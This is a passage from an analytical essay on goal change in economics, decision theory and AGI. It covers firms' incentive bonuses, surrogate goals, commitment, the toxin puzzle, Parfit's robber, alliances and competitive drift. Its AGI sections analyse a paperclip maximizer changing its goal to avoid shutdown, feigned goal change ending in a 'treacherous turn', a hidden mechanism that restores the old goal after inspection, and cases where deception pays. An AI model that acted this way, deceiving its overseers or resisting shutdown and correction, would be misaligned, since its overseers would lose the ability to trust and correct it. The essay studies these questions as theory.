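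Now suppose the first firm visibly adopts the new goal of maximizing its profit plus 22.5 for every unit it sells. The bonus affects its decisions as a fall in costs would, so its best output becomes (112.5 − q2)/2. The second firm still maximizes profit. The first firm now produces 45 units and the second 22.5, with a margin of 22.5.

Profit of the first firm = 22.5 × 45 = 1012.5

Profit of the second firm = 22.5 × 22.5 = 506.25

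These figures exclude the bonus because the old goal is profit alone. Measured by profit, the change is worth 112.5 to the first firm, and no other bonus would be worth more.

The first firm gains because its rival expects it to produce a lot and cuts its own output from 30 to 22.5. The first firm's goal really has changed. With the rival producing 22.5, a profit maximizer would produce only 33.75 and earn about 1139, but the first firm passes up that extra profit because it now wants sales as well. If the rival had expected it to produce only 33.75, the rival would not have cut its output so far.

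This advantage depends on how well the rival can see the new goal. If the rival did not know about it and kept producing 30, the first firm would produce 41.25 and earn about 773, less than the original 900. Suppose that the rival discovers the new goal with some probability and otherwise keeps producing 30, and that the first firm can tell which has happened. The old goal then recommends the change only if the probability of discovery is above about 0.53, so partial observability can be enough.

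The second firm can reason in the same way. If both firms can adopt a bonus, each firm's best bonus is a quarter of the difference between 90 and the other's bonus. Both bonuses meet this condition when they are 18. Each firm then produces 36 units at a margin of 18 and earns 648. If one firm kept plain profit as its goal while the other had a bonus of 18, it would earn 576. Each old goal therefore recommends the change, given the other firm's choice, but both firms earn less than if neither had changed.

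Being able to change its goal reduced the threatened paperclip maximizer's loss, which came from its makers' fear, but for the firms this ability causes the loss. If a law required both firms to maximize profit, each would earn 900. The old-goal criterion compares what one agent gets by changing its goal with what it gets by keeping it, while the other agent's choice stays fixed. It therefore doesn't guarantee a good result when everyone follows it.

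The result is not always bad, either. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell differentiated products (similar enough to compete, but not interchangeable) and choose prices instead of quantities, owners do best to give managers less than the marginal profit on their sales. In an invented example, each firm sells 30 units, minus its own margin, plus its rival's margin. If both maximize profit, each sets a margin of 30, sells 30 units and earns 900, as before. Now suppose the first firm visibly adopts a goal that subtracts 22.5 from its profit for every unit it sells. Each sale now counts for less, so the firm raises its margin to 45. The rival faces less price pressure and raises its own margin to 37.5. The first firm sells only 22.5 units but earns 1012.5, and its rival earns 1406.25. If both firms choose such a penalty, 30 per unit is each firm's best choice when the other also chooses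 30. Each then sets a margin of 60 and earns 1800.

| Which firms change their goals | Profits when firms choose output | Profits when firms choose price |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 900 and 900 | 900 and 900 |
| Only the first | 1012.5 and 506.25 | 1012.5 and 1406.25 |
| Both | 648 and 648 | 1800 and 1800 |

If a firm expects its rival to keep maximizing profit, its old goal gives it equally strong reason to change in both markets, since it gains 112.5 either way. But if both firms change, their profits fall by more than a quarter in one market and double in the other (at their customers' expense).

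Fershtman and Judd found that when firms choose output, uncertainty about future costs brings the managers' incentives closer to plain profit, while correlation between the two firms' costs moves them further away. An owner who hires a sales-minded manager still wants profit and may be able to change the manager's contract later. But if a machine rewrites its own utility function, there may be nobody left with the old goal to reverse the decision.

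### When a visible goal does harm

In the output model, a firm's best reply to a rival with a bonus is to adopt one too, but in other conflicts copying the rival is the worst possible reply. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly acquires a strong aversion to receiving less than $80, the other will probably let it have that much. If both acquire this aversion, they cannot agree and both get nothing.

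Assume that two ordinary agents would split the money equally, and that both agents must choose their goals at the same time. An agent that thinks the other will adopt the aversion with probability p can then expect:

Money from keeping the old goal = 50(1 − p) + 20p

Money from adopting the aversion = 80(1 − p)

Adopting the aversion is better whenever p is below 0.6. Two agents that each estimate p at 0.5 would both adopt it, expecting $40 with it and $35 without it, and both would get nothing. Each would have applied the old-goal criterion correctly, but the criterion depends on the agent's expectations, and these agents misjudged each other.

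An agent's old goal may well recommend acquiring a visible aversion to giving in to blackmail, since this would make the agent a poor target. But Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to define. A bargainer who insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer, whereas a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer has paid $3.95 does not. An agent with too broad an aversion might be unable to buy things, or to bribe some enemies to become allies when that would serve its old goal.

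Miller and colleagues also consider Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a loss so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the loss from giving in. Suppose a stranger demands 100 clips from a paperclip maximizer and threatens to destroy 10^15, and the machine gives the threat a probability of 10^−12. It would lose 1000 clips in expectation by refusing, so it gives in. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might change its utility function so that it no longer wants to give in to such threats. Once the stranger has made the threat, this change is worse by the old goal, because refusing is still expected to lose 900 more clips than giving in. The benefit has to come from deterring other strangers from making threats. If 50 of them would otherwise demand 100 clips each, the machine would lose 5000 clips by giving in to them all. If they could see that it would refuse and only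 one still tried, it would lose 1000 in expectation.

Honesty might seem a safe goal to adopt, since others will make better deals with an agent they can trust. Agents may even come under pressure to adopt it. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that you could cast before a first date, a criminal trial or a business negotiation, and that everyone would know compels you to tell the truth. People would be suspicious of anyone who did not cast it. Similarly, others would have reason to distrust an AGI that was known to be capable of making itself honest but chose not to.

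But honesty can also be a handicap. In another of their examples, an AGI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AGI will learn which. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, and destroy it if it knows the castle is weak. If the attacker is unsure, it will raid the surrounding fields, which does relatively little damage. Suppose these outcomes are worth 100, 0 and 80 to the AGI.

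If the attacker knows that the AGI can lie, it will learn nothing from what the AGI says, so it will always raid the fields. If the attacker knows that the AGI cannot lie, the AGI will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, and the attacker will conclude from silence that the castle is weak.

E[U1 | able to lie] = 80

E[U1 | unable to lie] = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

The old goal therefore recommends against honesty here, although it would recommend honesty if a raid left the AGI with less than 50. Game theorists use the term "unraveling" for the process that gives the weak castle away. Those with good news reveal it, so observers take silence as a sign of bad news. The AGI could solve the problem by visibly valuing both telling the truth and never discussing its defences. This more specific goal would leave the attacker unsure again, and the AGI would get its 80 while remaining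 honest about everything else.

### Decoy goals

An agent can also adopt a new goal because its enemies' attempts to frustrate that goal will serve the old one. Miller and colleagues take an example from a podcast by Robert Wiblin. A paperclip maximizer expects to meet hostile agents, so it visibly changes its utility function so that the creation of green paperclips harms it enormously. The hostile agents then make green paperclips to hurt it. This is a disaster by the new goal but a good result by the old one, under which paperclips of every colour counted.

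Suppose that, with its old goal, the machine would make 100 clips and its enemies would destroy 40, leaving 60. With the new goal, it would make only 70, because it has to divert some effort to fighting green clips. Its enemies would make 40 green clips, and it would melt 10 of them.

E[U1 | keep U1] = 100 − 40 = 60

E[U1 | hate green clips] = 70 + 40 − 10 = 100

The trick does not depend on a lie, because the machine really does hate green clips after the change, and its enemies really do harm it. The trick would fail against an enemy that knew the machine's original goal and wanted to frustrate it.

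Research on conflict between AI systems includes a related proposal, which Tobias Baumann calls a surrogate goal. The agent begins to care about something that doesn't matter under its original goal, so that others will threaten this instead of what it originally valued. A paperclip maximizer might, for instance, develop an aversion to metal spheres of one exact size. Anyone who wanted to extort clips from it could then threaten to make such spheres. If the agent refused and the threat was carried out, no clips would be lost.

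Suppose a threatener demands 20 clips from an agent and always destroys 50 if the agent refuses. The agent gives in with probability 0.7.

Expected clips lost with the old goal = 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29

Expected clips lost with the surrogate goal = 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14

For this to work, the agent has to respond to threats about spheres as it would have responded to threats about clips. If it gave in less readily, the threatener would do better to threaten the clips. The surrogate must also not attract many more threats than the original goal did. If spheres were so easy to make that the agent faced three threats instead of one, it would lose 42 clips on average, and its old goal would recommend not adopting the surrogate.

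Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalize the idea in their work on safe Pareto improvements. (A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off.) As in the economists' model, people have representatives who play a game on their behalf, and people can change their representatives' goals before play begins. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes that leave everyone at least as well off, however the original conflict would have turned out. The surrogate goal meets this standard if making spheres is no worse for the threatener than destroying clips, because the threatener still collects 20 clips with probability 0.7. It therefore has no reason to resist the change, unlike the firm whose rival adopted a sales bonus. The guarantee requires the representatives to play the new game exactly as they would have played the old one, with spheres in place of clips.

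## Could the agent gain the same advantage without changing its goal?

In most of these strategic cases, other agents look at the agent's goal to predict what it will do. If they could predict its behavior another way, they might treat it just as well without any change of goal. For instance, the rival firm would cut its output to 22.5 units if it knew that the first firm had bound itself to produce 45, even if the first firm still wanted only profit. An agent that can commit itself to a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, may therefore get the benefits of a new goal while keeping the old one.

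### A promise to Alice

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AGI promises a person called Alice a reward for treating it well. They give no numbers, so suppose that good treatment raises the AGI's U1 by 10 units and that giving the reward lowers it by 3. Alice chooses first, and she treats the AGI well only if she expects the reward. The two will never meet again.

Once Alice has helped, the agent already has its 10 units, and paying her would reduce them to 7. If it judges each act by its consequences, it won't pay. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the agent gets 0.

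Now suppose the agent visibly replaces its goal with U1 minus 5 units for every promise it breaks. Under this new goal, keeping the promise is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and breaking it is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The agent will pay, so Alice helps. Measured by U1 alone, the agent gets 7 instead of 0. Any penalty above 3 would have had the same effect.

Alice needs to be confident that the agent will pay, but she doesn't need it to have any particular motive. If the agent gave the reward to a third party, who would pass it on to Alice once she had helped, the agent would get 7 minus the third party's fee. If the agent had a policy of paying and were certain to follow it, it would get the full 7.

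Concern for its reputation can sometimes give the agent the same advantage without a change of goal. Suppose that after each round there is a chance of another, and that Alice never again helps an agent that has cheated her. The agent gets 10 once if it cheats and 7 in every round if it pays, so paying is worth more if the chance of another round is above 0.3. But Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that can change its goal has less to lose by ruining its reputation. It could cheat Alice, keep the 10, and then win back her trust by visibly acquiring an aversion to breaking promises. Alice therefore has less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation.

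The agent would do best by convincing Alice that it was committed and then not paying. If she detects the pretence with probability d, and refuses to help when she does, pretending is worth 10(1 − d). Real commitment is better only when d is above 0.3. If d is 0.2, pretending is worth 8, and the agent has no reason to change its goal or its policy. Philosophers who write about commitment mostly set this possibility aside. David Lewis, discussing nuclear deterrence in *Devil's Bargains*, objects that pretending cannot solve a puzzle in which pretending fails by definition.

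### Four ways to get 7 with the old goal

The philosopher David Gauthier calls an agent that always picks the act with the best consequences a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when it could gain by breaking them. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) illustrates the idea with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer who needs help first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he is indifferent to his neighbour, so returning the help would take time and gain him nothing. Gauthier leaves the farmer's concerns unchanged and changes only how he reasons from them. He argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, and that its benefits include the bargains it makes possible.

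Gauthier's test for whether to keep a commitment compares keeping it with never having made it. If the agent pays Alice, it ends up with 7, and if it had promised nothing it would have had 0, so it should pay even though it could have 10 by cheating. If the reward unexpectedly cost 12, paying would leave the agent with −2, and it could break the promise, which had turned out to be foolish. But the agent still has to keep an agreement that is merely worse than it might have been. For example, a buyer who offers $100 for something worth more than that to him should pay, even if he later realizes that the seller would have taken $50.

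In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent can reach the same result by assessing whole plans. A cautious planner would rule out any plan it expected to abandon, including the plan to accept Alice's help and then pay her, and would get 0. A resolute agent instead chooses the plan with the best overall result and carries it out because it chose it, provided that nothing unforeseen has happened. McClennen treats this as a coordination problem between a person's earlier and later selves. In Alice's game, both selves are better off with 7 than with 0.

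*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Suppose that Alice predicts the agent's choice by working through its decision procedure. If the output is "pay", she helps and the agent gets 7; otherwise she doesn't help and the agent gets 0. The agent therefore pays. Causal decision theory considers only what an act will cause, so it treats Alice's help as already settled when the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares claim a similar advantage for their theory in Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle about a man stranded in the desert. His only hope is a driver who will rescue him if she predicts that he will pay her afterwards.

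Alice's prediction need not be perfect. Suppose she is right with probability a, whichever policy the agent has. A policy of paying is then worth 7a and a policy of not paying is worth 10(1 − a), so paying is better when a is above about 0.59. But functional decision theory gives the agent no reason to pay if her prediction has nothing to do with how the agent decides. For example, she might trust every machine from a certain factory.

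In the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz's model of program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both do, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. The players still want only their own payoffs. In the same way, the agent could submit a program that pays Alice if she helps. This works only if the agent cannot replace the program afterwards, so the rules of the game provide the commitment, as the third party did. Gauthier, McClennen, and Yudkowsky and Soares all make the stronger claim that a rational agent would pay even if nothing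 prevented it from keeping the money.

### What the toxin puzzle isolates

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case that separates the benefits of a commitment from any benefit of carrying it out. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account hours before the time to drink. You may then change your mind. The contract forbids hypnosis, and also side bets that would give you another reason to drink.

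Kavka thinks you would find it extremely hard, if not impossible, to win the money. You know at midnight that when the afternoon comes, you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. He regards intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, so you cannot intend to drink just because the intention would pay, much as you cannot believe something just because the belief would pay. He allows that it might help if you took pride in never releasing yourself from a promise to yourself. Someone with that pride wants something that most people don't, so on Kavka's view a different goal might win the million where a mere resolution would not.

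Gauthier thinks you should form the intention and then drink. He imagines that you could spend the night tied to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If that would convince the billionaire, it would be worth the discomfort, but he argues that it would be even better to simply decide to drink and avoid the bad night. Someone who agrees with Kavka can accept all of this and still deny that you have a reason to drink once the money is in the bank. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters from Kavka's view, and Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes both their solutions.

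Under functional decision theory, the answer seems to depend on how the scanner works. If the scanner in effect predicts what your decision procedure will output tomorrow, you should drink, because you get a million dollars if the output is "drink" and nothing if it is "don't drink". If the scanner detects a mental state that you would have tonight regardless of what you were going to do tomorrow, drinking gains you nothing.

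Duncan MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that a policy cannot secure the same advantage while the old aim remains. Once the neighbour had helped with the harvest, the farmer would still want what he always wanted. By that standard, his most useful disposition would then be to break the agreement, so he should acquire it. The neighbour foresees this and does not help. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. Gauthier replied in correspondence that a way of deliberating whose commitments lapsed like this would not be the most advantageous. MacIntosh agrees, but he thinks that any way of deliberating from an unchanged aim will have the same defect.

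MacIntosh's solution is for the agent to change its goals before making the promise, so that it cares more about keeping promises of this kind than about its original goals. Unless some hidden mechanism restores the old goals, the agent will then have no reason to break the promise, because breaking it would be bad by its new standard. MacIntosh thinks this would not require a pill or a hypnotist, because a fully rational agent's desires would change by themselves whenever the change served those desires, as its beliefs change in response to evidence. This is a strong claim, and it is hard to believe of people, given the trouble they have with Kavka's offer. But an agent that can rewrite its own utility function could make the change even if the claim is false.

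The reversion problem arises only if the agent should reassess its policy by its future effects alone. Under resolute choice and functional decision theory, the agent instead applies U1 once, to the whole policy, and counts Alice's decision to help among the policy's effects even after she has made it. So whether the agent needs a new goal to get its 7 units depends on how a rational agent uses its existing goal.

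### Threats and risky promises

Gauthier's test allows fewer threats than promises. In another of his examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing, because the other will have to maintain most of the lane anyway. Suppose the lane is worth 10 to the second farmer and its upkeep costs 6, which the two have been splitting equally. He gets 7 if they share the work, 4 if he does it all, and 0 if he lets the lane fall into ruin.

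He could threaten to let it do so. If the threat works with probability 0.9, it is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, compared with 4 if he says nothing. But if it fails, carrying it out leaves him with 0, which is worse than the 4 he would have had without threatening. By Gauthier's test he should then not carry it out, and since he knows this in advance, he cannot sincerely make the threat. In earlier work, Gauthier had defended deterrent threats on the ground that an act is rational if it was best to intend it, and he admits that the new result is somewhat embarrassing.

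A visible desire for revenge would get the farmer his 6.3, so acquiring one would serve his old goal if he otherwise follows Gauthier's later theory. If he follows the earlier theory, he can make the threat and carry it out without changing his goal. The same change of goal can therefore be useful to one agent and pointless to another with the same utility function and neighbour.

Finkelstein (2013) points out in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk* that the difficulty arises for any assurance that involves risk, including some promises. Suppose Alice's help succeeds only four times in five, and she wants her reward either way. In advance, the bargain is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 to the agent. But if her help fails, paying her will leave the agent with −3, and without the promise it would have had 0. By Gauthier's test it should not pay, so Alice never tries. Finkelstein explores whether theories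 like Gauthier's could treat a chance of benefit as a benefit in itself. The agent would then have received a chance worth 8 for its 3 units. The farmer whose threat failed could presumably say something similar, since he too had a good chance of getting what he wanted.

### Parfit's robber

Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like the farmer's desire for revenge, but denies that this makes it rational to act on that desire. In his best-known example, adapted from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man complies, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will make him temporarily insane. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats are useless and that the man is in no state to call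 the police, and will probably leave. The man should clearly take the drug, but his actions under its influence are still irrational. He beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

Gauthier replies that these acts are rational because they help to convince the robber. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber has watched the man take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy acts now do only harm. They still come from a disposition that benefits the man, so on Gauthier's view they are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational.

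Parfit also argues that no version of Gauthier's principle gives the right answers about both threats and promises. In his example, a man on a desert island has made himself ignore all threats so that nobody can enslave him. This once saved his life. Now his companion threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut, and a rescue party has just landed. If it is rational to act on any disposition that has done more good than harm, he should refuse and die. Gauthier could avoid this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is useful to have. But then the agent in Alice's game should cheat, because its trustworthiness stopped being useful as soon as she had helped.

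Gauthier also argues that one cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy's success doesn't require the acts. The man's state of mind deters the robber, and the agent's disposition to pay persuades Alice. The beaten children and the 3 units are unwelcome side effects. Lewis similarly insists on judging the intention and the act separately. It also doesn't help Gauthier if people would be better off believing his theory, since a useful belief can be false. To illustrate this, Parfit imagines a demon that rewards people for believing that a rational agent must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

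Parfit's objection is strongest against the drugged man, whose acts serve nothing he wants, either before or after he takes the drug. It is weaker against paying Alice, because she would not have helped an agent that was not going to pay. A defender of resolute choice or functional decision theory could agree with Parfit about the drugged man, once his acts no longer influence anyone, and still hold that paying Alice is rational.

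The agent hands over the same 3 units in each case, but these answers lead to different descriptions of the payment. If Gauthier is right, the agent still has its old goal when it pays, and paying is part of the best course of action it could have chosen by that goal, so its conduct can easily be described as serving U1. If Parfit is right, only becoming trustworthy served U1, and the payment is a cost of having done so. If the agent has changed its aim as MacIntosh recommends, it pays because it now wants to keep its promise. The change served U1, but the agent is no longer trying to serve U1.

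### When others respond to the goal itself

Alice and the neighbour on the lane want to know what the agent will do, as do the blackmailer who might target an AGI and a bargainer facing someone who insists on $80. Here, a policy they could see and trust would work as well as a new goal, and whether the agent needs the new goal depends on its decision theory. The same seems true of surrogate goals, since a threatener cares only about whether threats against the surrogate will make the agent give in. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters in scenarios such as blackmail, but they do not pursue the question.

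Other agents may also respond to the goal itself. Suppose the paperclip maximizer facing shutdown has makers who care only about its conduct and can verify its policies. It could bind itself to look after its makers and make 50 clips, and would then expect the same 45 clips as with the mixed goal. But suppose instead that the makers inspect only its utility function, and shut it down with probability 0.9 if it values only paperclips. The policy is now worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 clips, which is less than the 10 it could expect by doing nothing, while the mixed goal is still worth 45. The machine cannot expect those 45 clips under any decision theory unless its utility function changes.

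The makers might have good reasons to inspect the goal. A policy that looks safe may not cover situations nobody foresaw, and a utility function may be easier to check than everything that follows from it. A program that reported only an AGI's utility function, like the one Miller and colleagues imagine, would not reveal a commitment that came from the AGI's way of making decisions.

The captor in Häggström's story, who can read the prisoner's source code, would also reject a mere policy of protecting ecosystems. A policy would fail even more clearly with the enemies who make green paperclips, because they want to frustrate whatever the machine values. If the machine fought green clips as a matter of policy but did not mind them, these enemies would have no reason to make any.

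## What happens to the old goal after the change?

When other agents respond to an agent's goal itself, the agent can get better treatment from them only by really adopting a new goal. It uses its old goal, U1, to decide whether to make the change, but then uses the new goal, U2, for every later decision, including whether to go back to U1.

This matters most when the change was a mistake. The threatened paperclip maximizer adopted its mixed goal, U2, because it expected its makers to shut it down otherwise. Suppose it later learns that they were bluffing, so it could have kept its old goal, U1, and made 100 clips instead of 50. It can still restore U1, but it will judge that option by U2. Let U2 be the average of the number of clips and the makers' welfare, scored from 0 to 100. Their welfare is 90 under U2, but it would be 0 if the machine went back to valuing only clips and used its makers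 as raw material.

Value of keeping U2, judged by U2 = (50 + 90)/2 = 70

Value of restoring U1, judged by U2 = (100 + 0)/2 = 50

The machine keeps U2, although it knows that it adopted U2 because of a false forecast. If it had built a factory in the wrong place, it would still want as many clips as possible and would move the factory. A mistaken change of goal is harder to undo because the agent loses its reason for undoing it. The argument for goal-content integrity now supports keeping U2, just as it supported keeping U1 before the threat. If the machine foresees this, its old goal gives it a reason to find out whether the threat is real before it changes goals.

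### Sincere change, pretence and hidden reversion

The machine did change its goal, though for the sake of clips, so it is not secretly still a paperclip maximizer. That would require it to keep U1 throughout and pretend to have U2 while others could punish it. Writers on AI safety call the moment when such a machine no longer needs to pretend the "treacherous turn". In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, the machine considers pretending but rejects it because its makers would be too likely to catch it.

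The difference shows later in the story, when the machine becomes intelligent enough to impose its will on humanity and its makers lose their power. With its original utility function, it would now turn every person into paperclips, but it doesn't because it no longer wants to.

However, the machine worries about what its past self may have done. Judged by U1, a permanent change of goal was worse than changing sincerely, passing every inspection, and having a hidden mechanism restore the old goal once the danger was over. The machine remembers being too unintelligent to build such a mechanism, but its past self might have planted that memory. It therefore uses considerable computing resources to search its own code. It even considers destroying itself to avoid becoming a paperclip maximizer again, but decides that reverting is too unlikely to justify this.

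Some invented numbers show how this search affects the original choice. Suppose the makers will certainly shut the machine down if they find the mechanism, which happens with probability d. If they don't find it, the machine survives with probability 0.9, as before, and reverts early enough to make 90 clips. The trick is then worth 0.9 × 90 × (1 − d) = 81(1 − d) clips by U1, which is more than the 45 clips from a permanent change if d is below about 0.44. Now suppose the changed machine also has an even chance of finding and removing the mechanism, and makes only 50 clips if it does. The trick is then worth 63(1 − d) clips, and d has to be below about 0.29.

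The two versions of the machine are therefore opponents. Miller and colleagues point out that any reversion would have to be involuntary, because by then the AGI would not want its old utility function back. They predict that many AGIs will take precautions against their own past selves. Changing goals is less attractive in the first place because these precautions use resources and because other agents, fearing a reversion, will put less trust in the change.

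### An alliance that ends with no clips

A second change can undo the benefit of the first, even if the agent makes both voluntarily and without being tricked. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance. To build trust, both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

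Miller and colleagues give no figures, so suppose that without the alliance there would be 40 clips and 40 tacks, and with it, 60 of each. War with the third agent would leave 20 of each. If the allies instead adopted that agent's goal, all three would make 100 tacks and no clips. U1 counts clips, U2 is the average of clips and tacks, and U3 is tacks minus clips.

| Outcome | Clips | Tacks | Value by U1 | Value by U2 | Value by U3 |
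|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Alliance, no third agent | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Alliance, then war | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Alliance, then U3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The former paperclip maximizer first compares 60 with 40 by U1 and adopts U2. When the third agent arrives, it compares 50 with 20 by U2 and adopts U3. Each change passes the test that applies at the time, but the agent that once wanted only clips ends up wanting there to be none. Even war would have been better by U1. For the thumbtack maximizer, the same two changes raise the number of tacks from 40 to 60 and then to 100, so they serve its original goal well.

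The first change looked safe because it was an exchange in which the paperclip maximizer gave up half its weight on clips and its ally took on the same weight. Miller and colleagues call this "conservation of preferences", and note that it makes alliances depart less from goal preservation than they might seem to. The third agent offers no such exchange, and after the second change no agent gives clips any positive weight.

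The problem can arise even when the paperclip maximizer foresees that it might meet the third agent. Suppose it expects this meeting with probability p. It also foresees that, if they meet, it will end up with 20 clips if it has kept U1 but will give in if it has U2.

E[U1 | keep U1] = 40(1 − p) + 20p = 40 − 20p

E[U1 | adopt U2] = 60(1 − p) + 0p = 60 − 60p

Adopting U2 is better whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4, the alliance is worth 36 clips and staying out of it is worth 32. The alliance is therefore the better choice under the old goal, U1, even after counting the 40% chance that it leads to no clips. If it does lead to none, the first change was still a good gamble by U1's standard, but the sequence of changes did not serve U1.

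In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a sequence with no surprises or threats. He adapts the story of Gandhi and the pill so that each pill lowers Gandhi's reluctance to murder by only 1%, and somebody offers him a million dollars to take each one. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very peaceful, so he accepts. Suppose each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous. The original Gandhi would like to stop after five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95% of the original reluctance, and he is content to go down to 90%. He keeps taking pills until he is killing everyone in sight.

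If the original Gandhi foresaw all this and could not stop it, the old-goal criterion would tell him to refuse the first pill. Alexander thinks refusing would be odd, since the first pill on its own is almost free money. His solution is for Gandhi to bind his later self, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills. The later Gandhi will wish that the limit were 90%, but he won't be willing to lose his possessions by breaking the agreement.

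### A clause that protects the old goal

Miller and colleagues propose a similar remedy for the paperclip maximizer. When it adopts U2, it should add a clause that gives it an enormous aversion to any later change of utility function that would be worse by U1. This also covers deleting the clause, since that would change the utility function. When the third agent makes its demand, the former paperclip maximizer now chooses war and gets 20 clips instead of none. At p = 0.4, the expected value of an alliance is 60 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 44 clips with the clause, compared with 36 without it.

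An agent might add such a clause every time it changed its goal. In the earlier version of their paper, Miller and colleagues explain how the clauses would accumulate. An agent moving from U2 to U3 would build into U3 an aversion to changes that were worse according to U2. Any later change would then have to be an improvement according to every utility function the agent had ever had.

The original agent may not want its successor to add a clause protecting U2. Suppose that, after adopting U3, the agent could move to a fourth goal that would lead to more clips but would be worse by U2. The clause would block the change, even though the change would be better by U1. The original agent might therefore also limit its successor's power to add clauses. But Miller and colleagues point out that this limit would make allies less willing to trust the agent. A thumbtack maximizer wants to know that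 its partner's concern for tacks will last, and the limit makes that concern easier to remove.

In the alliance example, the basic clause also has a cost for the ally. Suppose that if either partner refuses the third agent's demand, both end up at war. At p = 0.4, the thumbtack maximizer can expect 76 tacks from an alliance with a partner that has no clause, but only 44 with a partner that has one. It might therefore reject a partner with the clause. Let r be the probability that it accepts, and suppose that otherwise there is no alliance and the paperclip maximizer keeps U1. Insisting on the clause is then better by U1 only if

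r > (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)

The ally's probability of accepting has to be above 1/3 at p = 0.4 and above about 0.89 at p = 0.1. If the third agent is unlikely to appear, the clause is useful only when it barely reduces the ally's chance of accepting.

The clause also has a gap, because it restricts only changes of utility function, and the third agent could demand obedience instead. Suppose it tells the allies to stop making clips, melt down any they have and produce 100 tacks, but lets them keep whatever goal they like. By U2, obeying is worth 50 and war is worth 20, so the former paperclip maximizer obeys. The clause does not apply, because the agent has not changed its goal, and the agent again ends up with no clips. To close the gap, the clause would have to forbid any act that was much worse by U1 than the alternatives. But the more acts it forbids, the more the agent will behave as if it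 still had U1, and the less reason anyone has to treat it as an ally.

### Competition among many agents

Miller and colleagues also argue that competition could strip away nearly all of an agent's original goal. They make four assumptions:

1. Many AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An AGI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours will die.
3. All of them have the same technology.
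4. They do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

In the simplest model, each AGI meets a random partner every day for a game that resembles the prisoner's dilemma. An AGI can reliably signal cooperation only through its utility function. The more weight it gives to goals that influence others this way, such as treating its allies well, the more resources it gets. Someone choosing between two otherwise identical allies would prefer one that gives loyalty 51% of the weight to one that gives it 50%. If many AGIs are struggling to survive, each has to match the most attractive partner available, and the weight on everything else shrinks towards zero.

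A protective clause would not prevent this. Suppose an AGI makes one clip for every percentage point of weight that it still gives to clips, and its rivals raise their weight on loyalty from 50% to 51%. If the AGI follows, it makes 49 clips. Otherwise it dies and makes none, so by U1 it should follow. It faces the same choice at 52%, at 53% and so on, until the choice is between one clip and none. In the alliance example, the second change would have been worse by the original goal. Here, every step is better by that goal, given what the rivals are doing, although all the AGIs would have more of what they originally wanted if they had stopped at 50%.

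The assumptions are demanding, and Miller and colleagues are especially unsure about the fourth. The AGIs would have a strong reason to agree on a limit, and they could detect some violations because they can partly see each other's utility functions. But an AGI might lower its weight on clips where only one neighbour could see it. Miller and colleagues also doubt that the weight on clips would ever reach zero, since the protective clause would allow a change only if it increased the expected number of clips. In their story, the former paperclip maximizer ends up placing only a small percentage of its weight on clips but controls so much of the universe that it still devotes enormous resources to them.

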